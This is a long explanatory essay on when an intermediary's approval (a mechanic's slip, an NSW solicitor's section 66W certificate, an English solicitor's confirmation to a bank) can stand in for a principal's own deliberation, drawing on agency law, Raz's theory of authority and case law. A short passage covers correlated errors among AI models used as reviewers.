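# When an intermediary's sign-off can substitute for a principal's own deliberation

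## What a sign-off replaces, and two tests for when it may

Many decisions in law, medicine and computing go ahead on the approval of someone other than the person they affect. A solicitor's certificate can end a house buyer's right to withdraw, relatives can consent to treatment for an unconscious patient, and an artificial intelligence (AI) model can approve another AI system's actions so that the user does not have to check each one. A sign-off is an approval, certificate or consent that lets an action go ahead. It saves time and often brings in someone who knows more. It also replaces some or all of the affected person's own deliberation, meaning their informed weighing of the decision with enough time to change their mind.

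Suppose a woman who knows little about engines wants to buy a used car. She tells the seller she will buy it if a mechanic she chooses passes it. The mechanic inspects the car and signs a slip, and the seller sells her the car. She is the principal, because the decision is hers and the mechanic acts for her. The mechanic is the intermediary, whose approval stands in for her own judgement. The seller, who acts on the slip, is the relying party. The buyer wants the slip to be right, but the seller may only need it to close the sale.

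### Four things a sign-off can do

If the slip records only that the mechanic explained his findings and that the buyer understood them, he is certifying that she has deliberated. She still makes the choice, and the seller gets evidence that she made it knowingly. Whether the certificate is accurate doesn't depend on whether the purchase is sensible.

Suppose instead that she has told the mechanic to buy the car for her if he likes it. He then decides under authority she gave him and can revoke. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a widely cited summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to her control. The seller has some protection, because even without real authority the mechanic can bind her if the seller reasonably believes, based on something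 she said or did, that he has it.

A person in a coma can neither give authority nor take it back, so anyone who decides for her needs authority from the law or from a document she signed earlier. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority to do an act ends once he has notice that the principal has permanently lost the capacity to do it herself, unless a written instrument provides otherwise.

Finally, the mechanic might sign because he expects that she would approve if she thought about it. He is estimating her approval, and she may have authorised nothing. Relatives who apply the substituted judgment standard make such an estimate for a patient who cannot answer, but an AI reviewer may make one for a user who is at the keyboard and could be asked.

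Real sign-offs mix these kinds. Even an ordinary agent has to estimate, since his actual authority covers what he reasonably believes the principal wishes, given what she has communicated to him. But that estimate rests on her own words, and she can correct it. The differences matter because each kind fails in its own way. A certificate is defective if she did not understand, even if the car is good, while an agent's purchase is defective if he went beyond his instructions, even if he understood engines well.

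### What deliberation does for a person

Deliberation gathers information, and here the mechanic plainly beats the buyer. He can hear a worn bearing that she would take for road noise.

Deliberation also settles what she wants. She may start out looking for a cheap car and find, after a week of pricing insurance and counting the trips she really makes, that she would rather not own one. Nobody could have looked up that preference beforehand, because she did not yet have it. Taking time also makes her harder to pressure. A seller who mentions another buyer coming at four o'clock has less influence over her if she cannot sign until Thursday and will have talked to her sister by then.

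Finally, deliberation makes the decision hers. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains the value of this through the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world". When they decide how to act, they take on projects, commitments and relationships that partly determine what is valuable for them.

The mechanic's slip gives the buyer information about the gearbox but doesn't help her decide whether she wants a car at all. By removing her reason to wait, it may also leave her more exposed to pressure from the seller to buy quickly. A solicitor who asks awkward questions, by contrast, may help a client find out what she wants, and the wait for an appointment gives her a few days away from the other side. Whether an intermediary helps in these ways depends on how they do the job, which the signature doesn't show.

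### What an intermediary owes the principal

Relying on an intermediary creates what economists call an agency problem. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, describes it as arising whenever a principal engages an agent to use discretion that affects her welfare and that she cannot fully observe. Watching the agent closely is a poor remedy, since the lack of skill that made her hire him also stops her from judging his work. Paying him by results does not solve the problem either. Sitkoff gives the example of an estate agent on a 5 per cent commission who could raise the price of a house by $1,000 with $100 of extra effort. The owner would want him to make the effort, but he would earn only $50 from it, so he stops, without having lied or broken any promise the owner could point to.

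Lawyers deal with the problem by making some intermediaries fiduciaries, who are legally bound to act loyally and carefully for another person. A fiduciary may act in the moment, and the principal may hold him to account afterwards. Under the duty of loyalty, he must not profit from his position or let his own interest conflict with hers. Under the duty of care, he must show the skill of a reasonable or prudent person in his place, and a specialist must meet the standard of his speciality. Trustees, company directors and solicitors owe these duties automatically. Courts add others case by case, as an American appeals court did with an investment adviser who had presented himself as both expert and trustworthy.

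A principal may consent to her agent's conflict of interest only under certain conditions. The American Law Institute requires the agent to act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every material fact that he knows or should know would reasonably affect her judgement, unless she already knows it or does not wish to. Her consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that both could expect in the ordinary course. So even when she has handed over the rest of the deliberation, she must decide for herself whether to accept the intermediary's conflict, because he cannot approve it on her behalf.

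Many people whose recommendations replace a customer's thinking owe that customer no duty of loyalty. In *Hopcraft v Close Bros Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered the claim of Mr Johnson, a factory supervisor who bought his first car on credit in 2017 for £6,499. The dealer gave him a document promising to illustrate the finance product that best met his individual requirements, and he signed it without reading it. The lender paid the dealer £1,650.95 in commission and had first refusal on all the dealer's finance business. Nobody told Mr Johnson about that arrangement or the size of the commission. The court held that the dealer was not his fiduciary, because offering to find a suitable loan does not commit a seller with an obvious interest in the sale to putting that interest aside. Mr Johnson won on a different ground. The commission came to 25 per cent of the credit and 55 per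 cent of the total cost of the credit, and the court found his relationship with the lender unfair under consumer credit legislation. It awarded him the commission with interest, eight years after the purchase.

Fiduciaries also face limits on delegating their judgement. The British Columbia Law Institute explains that trustees were historically barred from delegating their powers because the person who sets up a trust picks them for their qualities. Exceptions have grown since the middle of the eighteenth century. The Illinois General Assembly's *Delegation by trustee*, a current American version of the rule, keeps the ban on delegating acts of judgement and discretion, except for those a prudent trustee of comparable skill could properly delegate. The trustee must choose the delegate carefully, set the scope and terms, and review the work periodically. A trustee who meets these duties is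 not liable for what the delegate does. Under the Restatement, by contrast, an agent who appoints a subagent stays responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Which rule applies determines who bears the loss when a sign-off relies on someone else's sign-off.

### Raz's two tests

Fiduciary duties govern an intermediary's conduct once he has the job. Whether the principal should defer to him at all is a separate question, which Raz's work on authority can help answer. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz described his problem as what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He had mainly governments and laws in mind, and his account applies only partly to sign-offs, because a command creates a duty while a sign-off usually just allows something to happen. But in both cases one person's judgement replaces another's, and Raz's tests help assess when it should.

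Raz set out the first test, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). McBride quotes the passage in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011). One person normally has authority over another if the other "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by following that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Reasons here are facts, whether or not the person is aware of them. For example, a crack in a car's chassis is a reason not to buy the car, even if the buyer doesn't know what a chassis is.

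On Raz's view, the mechanic's directive replaces the buyer's own weighing of the reasons it covers. If she treated his verdict as one more consideration alongside the pleasant colour and the seller's honest face, she would sometimes overrule him, and she would usually be wrong to. The directive must also rest on reasons that already apply to her, which rules out a mechanic who fails cars to send business to his brother's garage. The thesis justifies authority only for the people and matters where following it works better than deciding for oneself, so a retired mechanic buying the same car would have no reason to defer.

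Raz added the independence condition in later articles. It limits the first test to matters on which "it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a team of government psychologists who could direct a man named Alf to better friends than he would find unaided, though Alf should still choose his own. The same may hold for choosing a present for one's mother, even when a friend has better taste. The car's gearbox easily meets the condition, as few people care about diagnosing a gearbox themselves. It is harder to say whether the decision to take on five years of debt to own a car meets it, and Raz gives no method for weighing deciding well against deciding for oneself.

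The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that the first test can be satisfied where there is no authority. He imagined that he would provide better for his retirement by following a financial expert's directives than by judging for himself. Yet she would have no right to order him to invest, and he would not answer to her if he refused. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he called the benefits of deference "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority.

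Raz agreed that the expert has no authority over Darwall, but denied that she passes the test. She knows only that if he is to invest in a pension fund, it should be this one. Once she has told him and he believes her, he knows this as well as she does, so he gains nothing by obeying her rather than acting on what he now knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a second reply, that the independence condition may leave it to each person to decide how to organise their life.

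The first reply works for advice, since advice reaches the person who needs it. A sign-off often goes to someone else. The seller gets the slip, and the buyer may never learn what the mechanic saw, so the gap in knowledge that Raz closes in Darwall's example remains. Darwall's point still holds there. The mechanic's superior judgement gives the buyer a reason to defer, but it does not entitle the mechanic to commit her money unasked. The buyer or a rule of law must grant that entitlement.

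Raz also came to hold that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Placani criticises this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and Kirby finds support in Raz both for and against requiring the subject to actually believe that the authority qualifies. Whichever reading is right, a buyer who cannot tell a good mechanic from a bad one cannot use the first test, even if her mechanic would pass it.

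### Counting errors and costs

On results alone, the first test reduces to a comparison. A sign-off is better when

intermediary's error rate × stake + fee < principal's error rate × stake + cost of delay.

Put invented figures on the car. One in four cars at this price has a hidden fault that costs £4,000 to repair. The buyer, after two weeks of reading and test drives, spots a fifth of the faulty ones, so she ends up with a bad car 20 per cent of the time. The fortnight costs her £60 in bus fares. The mechanic spots four-fifths, which leaves 5 per cent, and charges £120. (Sound cars that either of them wrongly rejects are left out.)

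| Who decides | Error rate | Expected repair cost | Fee or delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone | 20% | £800 | £60 | £860 |
| Independent mechanic | 5% | £200 | £120 | £320 |
| Mechanic who passes every car | 25% | £1,000 | £120 | £1,120 |

The buyer does £540 better with the independent mechanic than alone. The bottom row shows that she would do better alone if the seller secretly paid him for each car he passed and he stopped reporting faults altogether. A milder conflict need not change the answer, because the two options break even only when the mechanic's error rate reaches 18.5 per cent, which means keeping quiet about roughly two-thirds of the faults he finds. If the fault cost £1,000 instead of £4,000, they would break even when he kept quiet about a little under half. The practical case for disclosure is that a buyer who doesn't know about the payment will keep using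 an error rate of 5 per cent, which is now too low.

The formula leaves out another option, which is to get the mechanic's report and still take the fortnight, for about £380. That is £60 more than relying on the slip, and it gives her time to resist the seller and to find out whether she wants the car. The comparison cannot measure those benefits because an error rate presupposes a right answer, which exists for the gearbox but may not exist for what she wants until she has thought about it.

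People who distrust one sign-off often ask for a second. How much that helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two reviewers wrongly accept bad items at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept a bad item is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

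If the reviewers' error rates are 10 and 5 per cent and their errors are uncorrelated, only the first term remains, and both miss the same 5 of every 1,000 bad items. If the weaker reviewer also misses everything the better one misses, both miss the same 50, and the weaker reviewer's check adds nothing. This happens when two mechanics read the same forged service history.

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 AI models to judge the same fixed claims. Errors in the models' written answers had a correlation of about 0.25, which in the example above would mean 21 joint misses per 1,000, four times the figure for independent reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlation between models that are individually accurate and between models from the same developer. Choosing a reviewer from a different model family helps less than one might hope. When Gorbett and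 colleagues paired models from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal states, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even across two different kinds of AI judge.

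## A solicitor's certificate that ends a house buyer's cooling-off period

In New South Wales (NSW), someone who signs a contract to buy a house normally has five business days to change their mind. A certificate from the buyer's solicitor ends that right. The buyer is the principal, the solicitor is the intermediary and the seller is the relying party. The solicitor certifies only that he explained some things, and the buyer gives up the five days and the chance to withdraw cheaply.

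The arrangement grew out of attempts to stop gazumping, in which a seller accepts one buyer's offer and then sells to another. *Gazumping, Disclosure & Cooling Off* (Zucker, Tripodina and Woodward, 2021) describes how, before 1988, weeks could pass between agreeing a price and receiving a contract, and another buyer could take the house in the meantime. To get both sides to sign quickly, Parliament required sellers to have a contract ready before they advertised and gave buyers a cooling-off period so that they could sign first and check afterwards. Buyers therefore do much of the thinking during this period that they used to do before signing.

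### Sections 66S to 66W, step by step

The rules are in the *Conveyancing Act 1919* (NSW). Most of the present wording comes from the *Conveyancing (Sale of Land) Amendment Act 1990*.

Under section 66S, the cooling-off period starts when the parties make the contract and ends at 5 pm on the fifth business day afterwards. In an example from the NSW Government's *Contracts and deposits when buying property in NSW*, a buyer who exchanges contracts at 10 am on a Tuesday has until 5 pm the next Tuesday. The seller can lengthen the period in writing without a lawyer. The parties can agree to shorten it, even orally, but their agreement has no effect until the buyer hands over a certificate that complies with section 66W.

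Section 66T removes the cooling-off period if the buyer gives the seller that certificate at or before the time of the contract. Even without a certificate, there is no cooling-off period for a sale at public auction, a sale on the same day as a failed auction, or a contract that results from someone exercising an option.

A buyer who wants to withdraw serves a written notice under section 66U. Under section 66V, the buyer then forfeits 0.25 per cent of the purchase price. The seller returns the rest of the deposit, and ordinarily neither side owes the other anything more.

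Under section 66W, the certificate must be signed by a solicitor or barrister who does not act for the seller or belong to the same firm as a solicitor who does. It must indicate its purpose and state that the signer explained to the buyer what the contract does, what kind of document the certificate is, and what follows from handing it to the seller. Zucker and colleagues summarise this as certifying that the buyer understands she has no cooling-off period, but the section requires only an explanation. The signer need not state that the buyer understood it, that anyone has inspected the roof, that a bank has agreed to lend, or that the purchase is a good idea. A solicitor who has advised the buyer against the purchase can therefore still sign truthfully.

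The seller has very little to check. He may rely on the document as valid for all purposes if it has the right form and "purports to have been signed by a solicitor or barrister". Read literally, this protection depends on the purpose and explanation stated in the document but not on the signer's independence, so the seller may not have to check whether the signer is independent.

Any contract term that would exclude these rules is void, so in an ordinary private sale the certificate is the only way to waive the cooling-off period. If the contract omits the prescribed notice about cooling off, the buyer can normally withdraw at any time before completion without paying the 0.25 per cent, but she loses that remedy too once she has given a certificate.

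### What has changed since 1990

The explanatory note to the NSW Parliament's *Conveyancing (Sale of Land) Amendment Bill 1989* described a waiver that required a certificate "signed by a lawyer". The Act now defines "solicitor" to include licensed conveyancers, who specialise in property transfers and need not be lawyers. A buyer may therefore waive the cooling-off period relying on an explanation from someone with narrower training than Parliament first had in mind, though that training is in conveyancing.

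By contrast, the *Conveyancing Legislation Amendment Act 2018* gave buyers of homes sold off the plan, typically before they are built, a cooling-off period of ten business days because, according to the NSW Government, the contracts are often large and complex. It also allowed regulations to limit how far an agreement and certificate may shorten this period, but that power does not extend to a certificate that removes the period altogether under section 66T.

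The latest changes, in the NSW Parliament's *Conveyancing and Real Property Amendment Bill 2025*, dealt with options and left section 66W untouched. Crane (2026), in *No cooling off period right*, explains that in 2021 the state's Supreme Court allowed a buyer to cool off after the seller used an option to compel the purchase, because the buyer had no choice at that point. The 2025 amendments removed that right. They also extended to these options the rules that give a cooling-off period when an option is granted, while the buyer still has a decision to make.

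### A certificate for a buyer who was in China

*Xu v Council of the Law Society of NSW*, which the state's Court of Appeal decided in 2009, shows how a certificate can go wrong. A solicitor explained a property contract to a man who wanted to buy, and the man signed it. Some days later the man told the solicitor's staff that his wife was buying too and had added her signature. Weeks after that, the solicitor signed a section 66W certificate covering "the purchasers", with the space for their names left blank. He had explained nothing about cooling off to the wife, who had been in China when somebody else wrote her name on the contract. The solicitor said he hadn't read the certificate.

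The court held that the solicitor had represented to the seller that the wife was a buyer who had knowingly waived her rights after proper advice. The seller was entitled to rely on that, and could have sued the solicitor for any significant loss. But the wife had never signed, and the certificate could not make up for that. The court observed that the exchange had failed to create a clearly enforceable contract. It called the solicitor's signing of the certificate irresponsible, reprimanded him publicly and fined him A$1,500.

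The case does not show how often certificates are false. A false one is also hard to notice, because the seller need not check whether it is true and most buyers complete the purchase without ever wanting to withdraw. If a real buyer signs the contract and receives no explanation, the sale still binds her, and she has to pursue her own solicitor for the loss.

### What withdrawing costs on a A$1,000,000 house

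A buyer who withdraws from a A$1,000,000 purchase during the cooling-off period pays 0.25 per cent of the price, or A$2,500. The standard form, the Law Society of NSW and Real Estate Institute of New South Wales's *Contract for the sale and purchase of land 2022 edition*, sets the deposit at 10 per cent unless the parties state otherwise. Here that is A$100,000, or 40 times as much. If the buyer pulls out after her solicitor has given the certificate, the seller may keep the whole deposit under the standard contract, as the law firm Stacklaw confirms. A seller who has to resell for less may also be able to claim further damages.

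The certificate also changes which bad news is worth acting on. Suppose the buyer gets bad news on the third day, and that without it the house would be worth its price to her.

| What she learns | With the cooling-off period | After a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs will cost A$1,000 | Keeps the house, loses A$1,000 | Keeps the house, loses A$1,000 |
| Repairs will cost A$60,000 | Withdraws, loses A$2,500 | Keeps the house, loses A$60,000 |
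| No bank will lend her the money | Withdraws, loses A$2,500 | Cannot complete, loses A$100,000 |

With the cooling-off period in place, she should withdraw over any problem that costs more than A$2,500, but without it she should withdraw only if the problem costs more than A$100,000. For a buyer who may be forced to withdraw, as in the bottom row, each percentage point of that risk adds A$975 to the expected cost of giving the certificate. At a 5 per cent risk, she is in effect paying about A$4,900 for a better chance of getting the house.

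### How sellers came to demand it

Sellers often insist that buyers waive the cooling-off period, although the waiver is formally the buyer's choice. In October 2018, REINSW's chief executive told buyers in *Cooling off and S66W* that it was "common for vendors to insist on this at exchange" (McKibbin, 2018). According to Stacklaw, the seller accepts an offer and sends the buyer's solicitor the contract with a section 66W certificate attached. If the buyer wants to keep the five-day cooling-off period, the seller often withdraws his acceptance and markets the house until he finds someone who will waive it. One seller's contract for a Sydney house in October 2025 already included a blank certificate for a solicitor to complete.

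Sellers have an understandable reason to want the certificate. A buyer who can leave for A$2,500 has something close to a cheap option on the house, and other buyers lose interest while she holds it. An article in Elite Agent, a trade publication for estate agents, quotes a manager at the agency Harcourts who finds that withdrawals are "more frequent than many agents expect". It also warns agents that they may not advise a buyer to sign a certificate or pressure her to get one, but the seller's terms still put that pressure on her.

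Competition pushes buyers to offer a certificate. If one buyer out of five offers one, she stands out and may get the house without outbidding the others. Once all five do, none has an advantage and the seller chooses on price as before, but each buyer now risks losing A$100,000. Still, any buyer who refused alone would do worse. Zucker and colleagues conclude that the regime probably doesn't work, especially in a rising market, and that most buyers are forced to waive the cooling-off period. They suggest scrapping it and making sellers provide more information, such as a pest report and a current survey. Elite Agent also recommends that sellers commission a building report early, but so that buyers will sign sooner.

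### The proposal to drop the legal advice

In 2020 REINSW asked NSW Fair Trading, the state's consumer regulator, for an amendment under which the solicitor or conveyancer would still have to explain the certificate and its effect, but not the contract.

REINSW complained mainly about delay. A buyer who makes an offer on Friday evening, before a Saturday morning auction, is unlikely to find anyone to explain the contract overnight. The seller must then accept an offer that the buyer may later rescind, or refuse it and risk getting less at auction. A buyer who is willing to waive the cooling-off period but can't find a solicitor may lose the house to someone quicker, so a law meant to prevent gazumping can cause it. REINSW also pointed to the warnings and prescribed documents already in every contract, and to auction buyers, who get no cooling-off period and aren't required to get advice.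 It added that Queensland did not require advice about the contract and that the Australian Capital Territory required advice only about the waiver.

The auction comparison exposes a real inconsistency, but a buyer knows about an auction in advance and can take the contract to a solicitor first. The comparison could equally support giving auction bidders more protection. The printed warnings are a weaker substitute, because many of them describe a risk without showing whether it affects the house in question. The standard contract has a list of some twenty bodies whose decisions might matter, followed by the instruction to "tell your solicitor". REINSW asked why New South Wales should differ if the system was working in Queensland and the capital territory, but offered no figures on how buyers there had fared.

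The best reason to keep the requirement is that, without it, a solicitor would certify that the buyer knew she was giving up five days when nobody had told her what she might need them for. In the Friday evening case, the buyer who can't get advice can still sign and keep her cooling-off period. The seller would prefer her not to have it, and the proposal would favour him over her.

### Victoria and Queensland abandoned the exchange

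Victoria's Sale of Land Act 1962 gives most house buyers three clear business days to withdraw, at a cost of A$100 or 0.2 per cent of the price, whichever is greater. Until 1 March 2012, it went further than the law in New South Wales by removing this right from buyers who had received independent advice from a solicitor before signing, whether or not they agreed to give it up. Those buyers were bound as soon as they signed, while buyers who signed without advice, or without even reading the contract, could still withdraw.

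The old rule gave buyers a reason to avoid solicitors until after they had signed, which is a bad time to learn what a contract contains. Since the change, a Victorian buyer can get legal advice before signing and still have the three-day cooling-off period.

Queensland no longer requires a lawyer's certificate to waive the cooling-off period. The Property Agents and Motor Dealers Act 2000 required one, but the Property Occupations Act 2014 lets the buyer waive by written notice. The Queensland Government's *Cooling-off period for residential property contracts (for buyers only)* describes waiver as the buyer's choice and puts the penalty for cancelling at up to 0.25 per cent of the purchase price. Without any intermediary's signature, the buyer can now give up her time to deliberate, perhaps under the same pressure from sellers and with nobody obliged to explain what she is losing.

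### Whether advice can do the work of time

McKibbin lists several uses for the five days, including settling finances, getting reports, evaluating the purchase and dealing with buyer's remorse. An explanation of the contract does none of these, though the buyer may learn from it which are urgent.

Economists call two things complements when having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when it makes the other less valuable. Writing V for how well the buyer ends up on average, advice and time are complements if

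V(advice and time) − V(time only) > V(advice only) − V(neither).

Suppose a solicitor points out that the contract doesn't depend on the buyer getting a loan. If the buyer has five days, she can ring her bank, find that it will lend A$50,000 less than she needs, and withdraw at a cost of A$2,500. If she must commit that afternoon, she can only refuse to sign and perhaps lose the house, or sign without knowing whether she can borrow enough. Five days without the solicitor's advice may not help much either, because she might not think to ring. But if the solicitor notices that the neighbours have a right of way through the garden, she can decide within the hour whether she minds, and more days add little. More days also add little for a buyer who had her loan approved and her building report done before she made an offer. She loses almost nothing through a section 66W certificate, but the certificate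 doesn't show whether she made those checks.

Several laws outside property law treat advice and time as separate protections. In the United States, the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 governs agreements in which an employee gives up age discrimination claims, usually in return for severance pay. The employer must advise her in writing to consult a lawyer. It must also give her at least 21 days to consider the agreement, or 45 if the offer is part of a programme for a group of employees. After signing, she has seven days to revoke it. Seeing a lawyer doesn't shorten any of these periods.

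Under the federal regulations, the employee may sign before the 21 or 45 days are up, but the employer may not induce her to do so by threatening to withdraw the offer or by paying early signers more. NSW sellers use similar methods to obtain certificates. Nobody can shorten the seven-day revocation period, even by agreement. The Supreme Court enforced the Act strictly in *Oubre v Entergy Operations* (1998). Dolores Oubre's employer had given her 14 days to consider and no time to revoke. She signed and collected $6,258, but could still sue for age discrimination without first paying the money back.

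California had to decide expressly whether a lawyer's advice could replace a waiting period for premarital agreements, in which couples settle their property rights before marrying. In 2000 its Supreme Court upheld an agreement that the baseball player Barry Bonds's fiancée had signed the day before their wedding, without a lawyer of her own. The legislature responded with section 1615 of the Family Code, which required seven days between first receiving the agreement and signing it. In 2011 a state appeals court held that this wait did not protect a woman who had had a lawyer from the outset. The legislature reversed that result for agreements signed since 1 January 2020. A court must now treat an agreement as involuntary unless each party had seven days with the final text, whether or not they had a lawyer. A party may waive legal representation in a separate document, but cannot waive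 the seven days. In New South Wales, by contrast, a house buyer can waive the cooling-off period, but only by seeing a lawyer or conveyancer. US federal rules on sterilisation also impose a 30-day wait that a doctor's explanation does not replace.

British employment law relies on advice instead. Under section 203 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employee who signs a settlement agreement gives up the right to bring the claims it covers only if an independent adviser has told her about its terms and their effect on her ability to go to a tribunal. The adviser may be a lawyer, or a suitably authorised trade union or advice centre worker, but must not be acting for the employer. The section sets no minimum time for considering the agreement. A code of practice from Acas, the public body that helps resolve workplace disputes, recommends at least ten calendar days unless the parties agree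 otherwise.

| Law | Must the person have advice? | Does advice shorten the time? |
|---|---|---|
| NSW house sales | Only to waive the period | Yes, through the certificate |
| Victorian house sales since March 2012 | No | No |
| Queensland house sales | No | No, but the buyer can waive it |
| US waivers of age claims | No, but the employer must recommend it | No |
| California premarital agreements | Yes, unless waived in writing | No |
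| British settlement agreements | Yes | The statute sets no time |

Unlike section 66W, the British rule requires an insurance policy or professional indemnity to cover the employee's losses if the advice is bad. This cover must be in force when the adviser gives the advice, and the agreement must identify the adviser. An employee who signs away a good claim on poor advice therefore knows whom to sue and that there should be money to pay her. The NSW certificate also carries a name, but section 66W requires only that it appear to be the name of a solicitor or barrister.

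## A solicitor's confirmation that a guarantor understood the risk

English banks rely on solicitors in a similar way when someone puts up the family home for a partner's debts. Typically, a husband wants to borrow for his business, and the bank asks his wife to guarantee the debt and give it a charge over her share of the house. The charge lets the bank have the house sold if he doesn't repay. The wife is the principal, her solicitor is the intermediary and the bank is the relying party. The solicitor's letter is meant to stop her arguing later that the guarantee doesn't bind her. It doesn't end a cooling-off period, as the certificate in New South Wales does, because she has none.

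### Undue influence and the bank's problem

A court can set aside a transaction if one person obtained another's agreement by undue influence. This includes threats and other overt pressure, as well as abuse of trust, as when a husband who makes the couple's financial decisions puts his own interests before his wife's. The wife has to prove undue influence, but she doesn't always need direct evidence. If she shows that she trusted him with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the court may infer undue influence unless someone gives a good explanation. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts doesn't ordinarily call for one, since the business often supports them both.

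The husband commits the wrong, but the wife's contract is with the bank, which normally doesn't know about the wrong. Traditionally she could escape the contract only if the bank did know. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, changed this in *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993). Some transactions now put the bank "on inquiry", and it may lose its security if it fails to take reasonable steps to protect the wife. These steps should make undue influence less likely, whether or not they would uncover it. Despite the phrase, the bank doesn't have to inquire into anything.

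The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), a judgment on eight appeals, is the leading authority on those steps. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main speech, held that a bank is on inquiry whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. The same applies to husbands, unmarried partners and any other guarantor whose relationship with the borrower isn't commercial. Because the threshold is low, bank staff don't have to assess a couple's marriage. Lord Hobhouse reduced a dispute to three questions: whether the husband used undue influence, whether the bank was on inquiry and, if so, whether it took reasonable steps. A wife who fails to establish undue influence loses, even if the bank behaved badly.

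Lord Nicholls also wanted couples to be able to borrow against their homes. Firms with fewer than ten employees made up about 95 per cent of British businesses, and they depended heavily on bank loans, many secured by second mortgages. He reasoned that banks would stop lending on a wife's signature if it were less binding than anyone else's.

### From a private meeting to a solicitor's letter

In *O'Brien*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson had said that a bank should insist on a private meeting with the wife. Its representative would tell her how much she might owe, warn her of the risk and urge her to take independent legal advice. If the bank knew facts that made undue influence probable, it should insist that she get separate advice.

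The banks kept asking for a solicitor's written confirmation that he had explained the documents, rather than holding the meetings. They didn't want responsibility for advising the wife, and they feared lawsuits about what their staff had said to her. Customers who defaulted already often claimed that a branch manager had promised to keep supporting the business. Lord Nicholls accepted that the bank was best equipped to explain the loan, but found its reluctance understandable. The House of Lords let banks rely on the solicitor, provided they followed a set procedure in future.

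The bank must first write directly to the wife. It tells her that it will require a solicitor's written confirmation, and that afterwards she should not be able to dispute that the documents bind her. It asks her to name a solicitor, who may be her husband's, and waits for her to reply directly. It then sends the solicitor the husband's current debts and overdraft limit, the purpose, amount and terms of the new loan, and any written application he made. This information is confidential, so the transaction can't proceed unless the husband agrees to its release. If the bank suspects that he has misled or pressured her, it must tell the solicitor why. Finally, it must obtain the solicitor's written confirmation.

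Lord Nicholls also set a "core minimum" for the solicitor's advice. He called the poor quality of the advice given the "most disturbing feature" of some of the appeals. The solicitor should see the wife face to face, without her husband, and avoid technical language. He begins by explaining that the bank will use his involvement against her if she ever disputes the guarantee. He then explains what could happen to her if she signs, including losing the house and going bankrupt. They discuss the new loan, the limit of her liability, the bank's power to lend her husband more without asking her, and what else could repay the debt if the business failed. He must make clear that the decision is hers alone. Finally, he asks whether she wants to go ahead or would like him to negotiate, perhaps for a lower cap on what she could owe. He may write to the bank only with her permission, and must refuse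 to do so if the bank withholds information he has asked for.

Under the procedure, banks involve the wife earlier than they used to, but there is no minimum time for her to think. Mrs Gill, one of the eight wives, learned of the charge over her home on the day she signed it. She told the trial judge that "with time for more reflection" and a solicitor of her own she would never have signed. The House of Lords dismissed her appeal. Lord Scott thought a wish for more time quite inadequate to show undue influence, particularly as the trial judge had found her enthusiastic about the garage her husband was buying.

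### Advice is not approval

The Court of Appeal had asked more of solicitors. The solicitor had to satisfy himself that the wife was free from improper influence, and consider whether anyone could sensibly advise her to sign. If he wasn't satisfied, he had to advise her not to sign. If she persisted, he had to stop acting for her and tell the bank he had done so.

The House of Lords rejected a general rule that the solicitor must approve of the guarantee before confirming that he explained it. It preferred Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton's view in *In re Coomber* (1911): "I do not think that independent and competent advice means independent and competent approval". Someone independent should clearly explain the nature and consequences of the guarantee to the wife giving it, and she, as a competent adult, then decides. A solicitor who thinks the guarantee unwise should tell her so and give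 his reasons. If she still wants to sign, he should not block the transaction by refusing to confirm that he explained it. He should withdraw only where it is "glaringly obvious that the wife is being grievously wronged".

The rule protects a wife who knows that the business may fail and wants to support it anyway. If banks needed the solicitor's approval, he could veto what she did with her own property. Raz's independence condition also supports the rule, because many people would want to decide for themselves whether to risk a house for a spouse, even if a lawyer would decide better.

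But a guarantor can fully understand a transaction and still be under undue influence. Lord Nicholls accepted this, and Lord Hobhouse called it a fallacy to confuse understanding with acting freely. In Mrs Coleman's appeal, Lord Scott doubted that any explanation would have led her to refuse her husband, because her upbringing in a Hasidic community had taught her to follow his judgement in business without question. The bank accepted that her husband had used undue influence, but it kept its charge because a solicitor's employee had certified that she understood the document and had signed of her own free will. In fact, the employee had only asked her husband whether he had explained it to her.

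### Two wives and two solicitors

Mr and Mrs Etridge sold their house in 1988 for £240,000 and bought another, in her name, for £505,000. Mr Etridge borrowed part of the money from the Royal Bank of Scotland, which took a charge over the new house as security for all his debts to it. The bank asked the solicitors handling the purchase to explain the charge to Mrs Etridge. One of them witnessed her signature and wrote on the document that he had explained it and that she said she understood. He had given her no advice. She trusted her husband and signed without reading, unaware that she was charging the house. The bank demanded its money in 1990 and later sued for possession.

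Mrs Etridge lost in the House of Lords. The trial judge had found no undue influence, which was enough to decide the case. Lord Scott added that the bank could rely on the solicitor's confirmation even though it was false, since the bank had no way of knowing that.

Mrs Wallace owned a London flat with her husband, who borrowed £120,000 for his private clinics. The bank sent the charge to a solicitor with instructions to "attend to the necessary formalities for us". She said she spent three or four minutes in his office and that he explained nothing. He wrote beneath her signature that he had explained the document, "she appearing perfectly to understand it". Lower courts ordered her out of the flat without a trial, but she won her appeal and the right to defend the claim.

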